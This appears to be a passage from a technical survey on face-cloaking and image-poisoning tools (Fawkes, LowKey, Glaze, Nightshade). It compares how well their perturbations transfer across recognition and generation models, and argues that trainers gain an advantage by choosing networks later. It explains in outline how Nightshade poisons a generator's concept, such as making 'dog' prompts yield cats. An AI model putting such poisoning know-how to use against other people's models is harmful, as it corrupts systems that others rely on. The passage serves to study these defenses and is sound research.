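within a limit on visible distortion, where $\phi$ is a substitute's feature extractor. The formula resembles feature collision, but the purpose is different. A cloaked photo keeps the user's real name and has to leave the region where the user's real photos lie.

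Many face-recognition systems store labelled photos and give a new photo the name of its nearest neighbour in feature space. Let $\psi$ be the trainer's extractor, $t$ a new, unaltered photo of the user, $x'_1,\dots,x'_k$ the user's cloaked photos, and $y$ any stored photo of another person. The system names the wrong person when

$$\min_j\|\psi(x'_j)-\psi(t)\| \;>\; \min_y\|\psi(y)-\psi(t)\|.$$

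The cloaked photos can end up anywhere far enough from the user's real features, which is easier to achieve than a collision. But every photo has to move, because a single one that stays close to those features is enough for a match.

*LowKey* (Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues, 2021) pushes a photo's features as far as possible from the originals, averaged over four substitute models, while penalising visible changes. It doesn't use the other person's photo.

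Two later tools are meant to protect artists from image generators. *Glaze* (2023) is meant to stop people from fine-tuning a generator on an artist's work to copy the style. It uses a generator to repaint the artwork in another style, such as Van Gogh's, then moves the original's features towards those of the repainted version. Both pictures show the same scene, so the change mostly affects features related to style.

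*Nightshade* (2023) attacks what an image generator learns about a word. To poison "dog", the tool alters captioned photos of dogs so that their features match those of generated pictures of cats. The captions remain correct, but a generator trained on enough of these photos produces cats when a user asks for dogs.

### Transfer in the developers' own tests

Shan and colleagues trained four face extractors, using two architectures and two datasets. Cloaks made on one extractor only slightly shifted the features that another extractor, with a different architecture and training set, computed from the photos. They then adversarially trained the substitutes, and the new cloaks prevented recognition 95% to 100% of the time on every other extractor. This fits Springer and colleagues' finding that attacks made on slightly robust substitutes transfer better.

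The researchers also uploaded cloaked photos of one co-author to three commercial face recognition services. Cloaks made with ordinary substitute models prevented recognition 100% of the time on Microsoft's service, 34% on Amazon's and 0% on Face++. Cloaks made with the robust substitute models worked every time on all three, but only one person's face was tested.

Cherepanova and colleagues got very different results for Fawkes when they cloaked photos of 100 people. Amazon still identified 77.5% of new photos correctly and Microsoft 74.2%, compared with 93.7% and 90.5% without cloaks. With LowKey, the figures fell to 0.6% and 0.1%. The two teams used different test sets, but Cherepanova's team ran the released Fawkes code at its strongest setting, so its results are probably the better guide to the protection users got.

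Their tests also show that LowKey works better with several substitute networks. They counted a photo as recognised if the right person appeared among the 50 closest matches. When cloaks were made using one network, that network still recognised under 1% of photos, while others recognised between 1.5% and 53%. With four substitutes, the rate was at most 5.5% on any of the eight networks tested. However, the four networks not used to make the cloaks differed from the other four only in depth, and all eight were trained on the same faces.

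A test with full-size images supports the point that every cloaked photo has to work. Amazon recognised 32.5% of new photos when it had an average of 17 stored photos per person, but only 11% when it had five. These rates are close to the 33% and 11% we would expect if each cloaked photo had an independent 2.3% chance of producing a match.

For artwork, *Glaze* reports a test in which the artist's substitute and the copier's generator used extractors with different architectures and, in one case, different training data. Artists judged the protection successful in over 90% of their ratings. The rate was about the same on a commercial copying service whose model Glaze's developers did not know. But this standard is loose, because artists also counted poor-quality copies as successful protection.

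*Nightshade* gives the most complete transfer results. It used each of four generators to make 200 poisons per concept, then trained all four on them. The table shows how often a classifier judged that the resulting pictures did not show what the prompt asked for.

| Poisons made on | Latent diffusion | Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Diffusion XL | DeepFloyd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion | 96% | 76% | 72% | 79% |
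| Stable Diffusion 2 | 87% | 87% | 78% | 86% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 90% | 85% | 91% | 90% |
| DeepFloyd | 87% | 81% | 80% | 90% |

The average success rate is 91% when the two generators are the same and 83% when they differ. That drop is much smaller than in the 2021 benchmark, where Bullseye Polytope lost about nine tenths of its success. Part of the reason may be that any wrong concept counts as a success. Clean generators also produced errors by this measure, but less than 8% of the time.

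The table provides some indirect evidence about newer models. Poisons made on Stable Diffusion XL, then the newest Stable Diffusion model, succeeded 88% of the time on the other three generators, while poisons made on those three succeeded only 77% of the time on Stable Diffusion XL. The 77% figure is more relevant to someone who posts a picture today, because they cannot make the cloak on next year's generator. But all four generators already existed when the developers made the poisons, so none of these results measures transfer to a later model.

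### Face cloaks on other extractors

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) reported the most direct independent test in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*. Using photos of 530 celebrities, they cloaked all the stored photos of one person and measured how often a nearest-neighbour system misidentified that person's unaltered photos. They repeated this for 20 people. The table shows which cloaks substantially raised the error rate.

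| Trainer's extractor | Fawkes 0.3 (July 2020) | LowKey (January 2021) | Fawkes 1.0 (April 2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace | Yes (its substitute) | Yes | Yes |
| FaceNet, VGG-Face, ArcFace | No | Yes | Yes |
| Celeb1M | No | Yes | Yes (its substitute) |
| MagFace (March 2021) | No | Yes | No |
| CLIP, adapted to faces (January 2021) | No | No | No |

The release dates suggest that the cloaks failed because the networks were different from the substitutes, whether or not they were newer. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues present these results as evidence that a trainer can defeat cloaks by waiting for better models, but Fawkes 0.3 failed on extractors older than the tool, MagFace came out a month before Fawkes 1.0, and CLIP appeared in the same month as LowKey. LowKey also worked on MagFace, which came out two months after LowKey.

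The CLIP result also depended on how the model was fine-tuned. Ordinary fine-tuning on faces gave CLIP over 95% accuracy but removed most of its resistance to cloaks, so the researchers averaged the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. The resulting model misidentified 16% of photos under LowKey, compared with about 8% without cloaks. A trainer who cared only about accuracy on ordinary photos could have ended up with a more vulnerable model.

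#### Adversarial examples over five years

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested the effect of time more directly with adversarial examples. They altered ImageNet photos to fool four networks from 2015 or earlier, allowing pixel changes of up to 16 brightness steps, and tested the photos on later networks. These are some of the results:

| Network | Year | Accuracy on original photos | Accuracy on altered photos |
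|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 2015 | 76% | 8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2016 | 77% | 11% |
| Dual Path Network | 2017 | 80% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101, weakly supervised | 2018 | 85% | 49% |
| ResNeXt-101, semi-supervised | 2019 | 82% | 26% |
| ResNeSt-101 | 2020 | 79% | 38% |
| ViT-16 (a vision transformer) | 2020 | 83% | 57% |

The attack is clearly weaker against later models. The researchers call it nearly ineffective on them, which is too strong, since the vision transformer still lost 26 percentage points. The decline is also uneven. The weakly supervised network from 2018 resisted the attack better than two later networks did, so design and training data seem to matter as well as age.

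### Why it helps to move second

The order of moves gives the trainer an advantage whatever the exact success rates are. Let $f$ be any network the trainer might use. For lasting protection, a cloak $\delta$ has to satisfy

$$\exists\,\delta\;\;\forall f:\;\delta\text{ fools }f.$$

With an adversarial example, the trainer commits to a network first and the attacker responds to it, so the attacker needs only

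$$\forall f\;\;\exists\,\delta:\;\delta\text{ fools }f.$$

The second condition is much weaker, because every network can have a cloak that fools it even if no single cloak fools them all. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that CLIP is still vulnerable to adversarial examples, so someone could design a cloak that works on it, but the new cloak would not help people whose photos the trainer already has.

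"Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition" describes the contest between users and the model's trainer as a game in rounds. In each round, users post new pictures and the trainer adds them to the old ones. If the trainer finds a network that can identify people from pictures posted up to 2021, for example, the trainer can use only those pictures, and better cloaks in 2022 make no difference. Faces change slowly, so old photos can remain useful for a decade.

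One experiment shows why updating a cloaking tool does not repair past failures. Celeb1M always misidentified a person whose photos were all cloaked with Fawkes 1.0, but its error rate was only 6% when half the photos had the older cloak instead. Uploading a single uncloaked photo also greatly weakened the protection.

A trainer who doesn't want to wait for a newer model can use the public tool to cloak photos of other people, then train a network to recognise those people despite the cloaks. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did this with half of the celebrities in their dataset, and the resulting network recognised cloaked users about as well as everyone else. This task is easier than ordinary adversarial training, which has to prepare a network for attacks designed against it, because the cloaks are already fixed.

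Being able to choose a network after photos are cloaked does not by itself guarantee that a trainer can defeat every cloak. Some future network must also resist the cloak, and whether one will is an empirical question. But the trainer can try many networks and needs only one that works. Many people also have uncloaked photos online from before these tools existed, so even a perfect cloak would come too late to protect them.

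In all these tests, the trainer used the cloaked pictures without trying to remove the cloaks. A trainer can also filter or restore the pictures first. If that works, it shows that the cloak can be removed, but not that it failed to transfer, because the original cloaked pictures might still have fooled the same network.

### The developers' replies

Shan and colleagues acknowledged from the start that Fawkes was not future-proof, but they expected cloaks to improve along with recognition systems. Ben Zhao, one of the developers, told the University of Chicago's computer science department that countermeasures might work in the short term but that tools like Fawkes would keep a significant role in the long run.

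In 2021 Microsoft's service suddenly began to recognise people from some cloaked photos. According to *How to stop AI from recognizing your face in selfies*, the Fawkes team didn't know why, but released an update that worked against the service again. UChicago CS described this as a "cat-and-mouse arms race". The update could protect new photos, but not those that Microsoft or anyone else had already collected.

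The Fawkes team's later survey, *SoK* (2021), concedes much of the argument. It accepts that a trainer can try as often as they like to defeat the protection on an old photo, and that even routine improvements in face recognition can defeat it. It concludes that no existing tool gives lasting protection, and recommends looking for provable guarantees or ways to stop usable photos from being collected.

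*Glaze* makes a stronger case for cloaking artwork. When it tested the countermeasure of training on cloaked pictures, artists still judged the protection successful in over 88% of their ratings. The paper argues that a weakened cloak may fail to change a face classifier's answer, but any remaining shift in a generator's features will alter the picture it produces. Styles also change more than faces do. Over 81% of the artists surveyed said their style had changed during their career, and half of those were less concerned about theft of their old styles.

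This reply is limited because the countermeasure also made the generator's pictures worse, which helped Glaze's score, and a better generator might avoid that problem. The developers also tested Glaze against PEZ, a newer method that copies a style from a single picture, and found that the cloak still worked. But they too warn that future methods could defeat it.

### What this means for other poisoners

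An ordinary poisoner also has to release images before the victim chooses a network. A victim who later switches to a different network can therefore defeat clean-label poisons too, even without knowing about them and switching only to gain accuracy. Training on examples of the attack threatens a poisoner less if the method is kept private, since the victim cannot generate similar poisons.

In one respect, a poisoner has an easier goal than someone using a face cloak. The cloak fails if any network recognises the user, whereas the poisoner may need to fool only one. If a cloak has an 80% chance of working on each of ten networks, independently, it has only an 11% chance of working on all ten. A poison with a 10% chance on each network has a 65% chance of working on at least one. Real networks share weaknesses, so their outcomes are not independent, but the difference in goals remains.

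A poisoner can also try again more easily than someone who cloaks photos. A failed clean-label poison is usually another correctly labelled training image, so it does little to stop a better poison released later, while a failed cloak leaves a usable photo of the person in the trainer's collection. Fooling one particular victim model is still difficult, though. Fawkes 0.3 failed on networks that were already public when it came out, even though its cloaks only had to move photos away from the user's real features. A feature-collision poison has a harder task, because it has to reach one particular point in the model's feature space.
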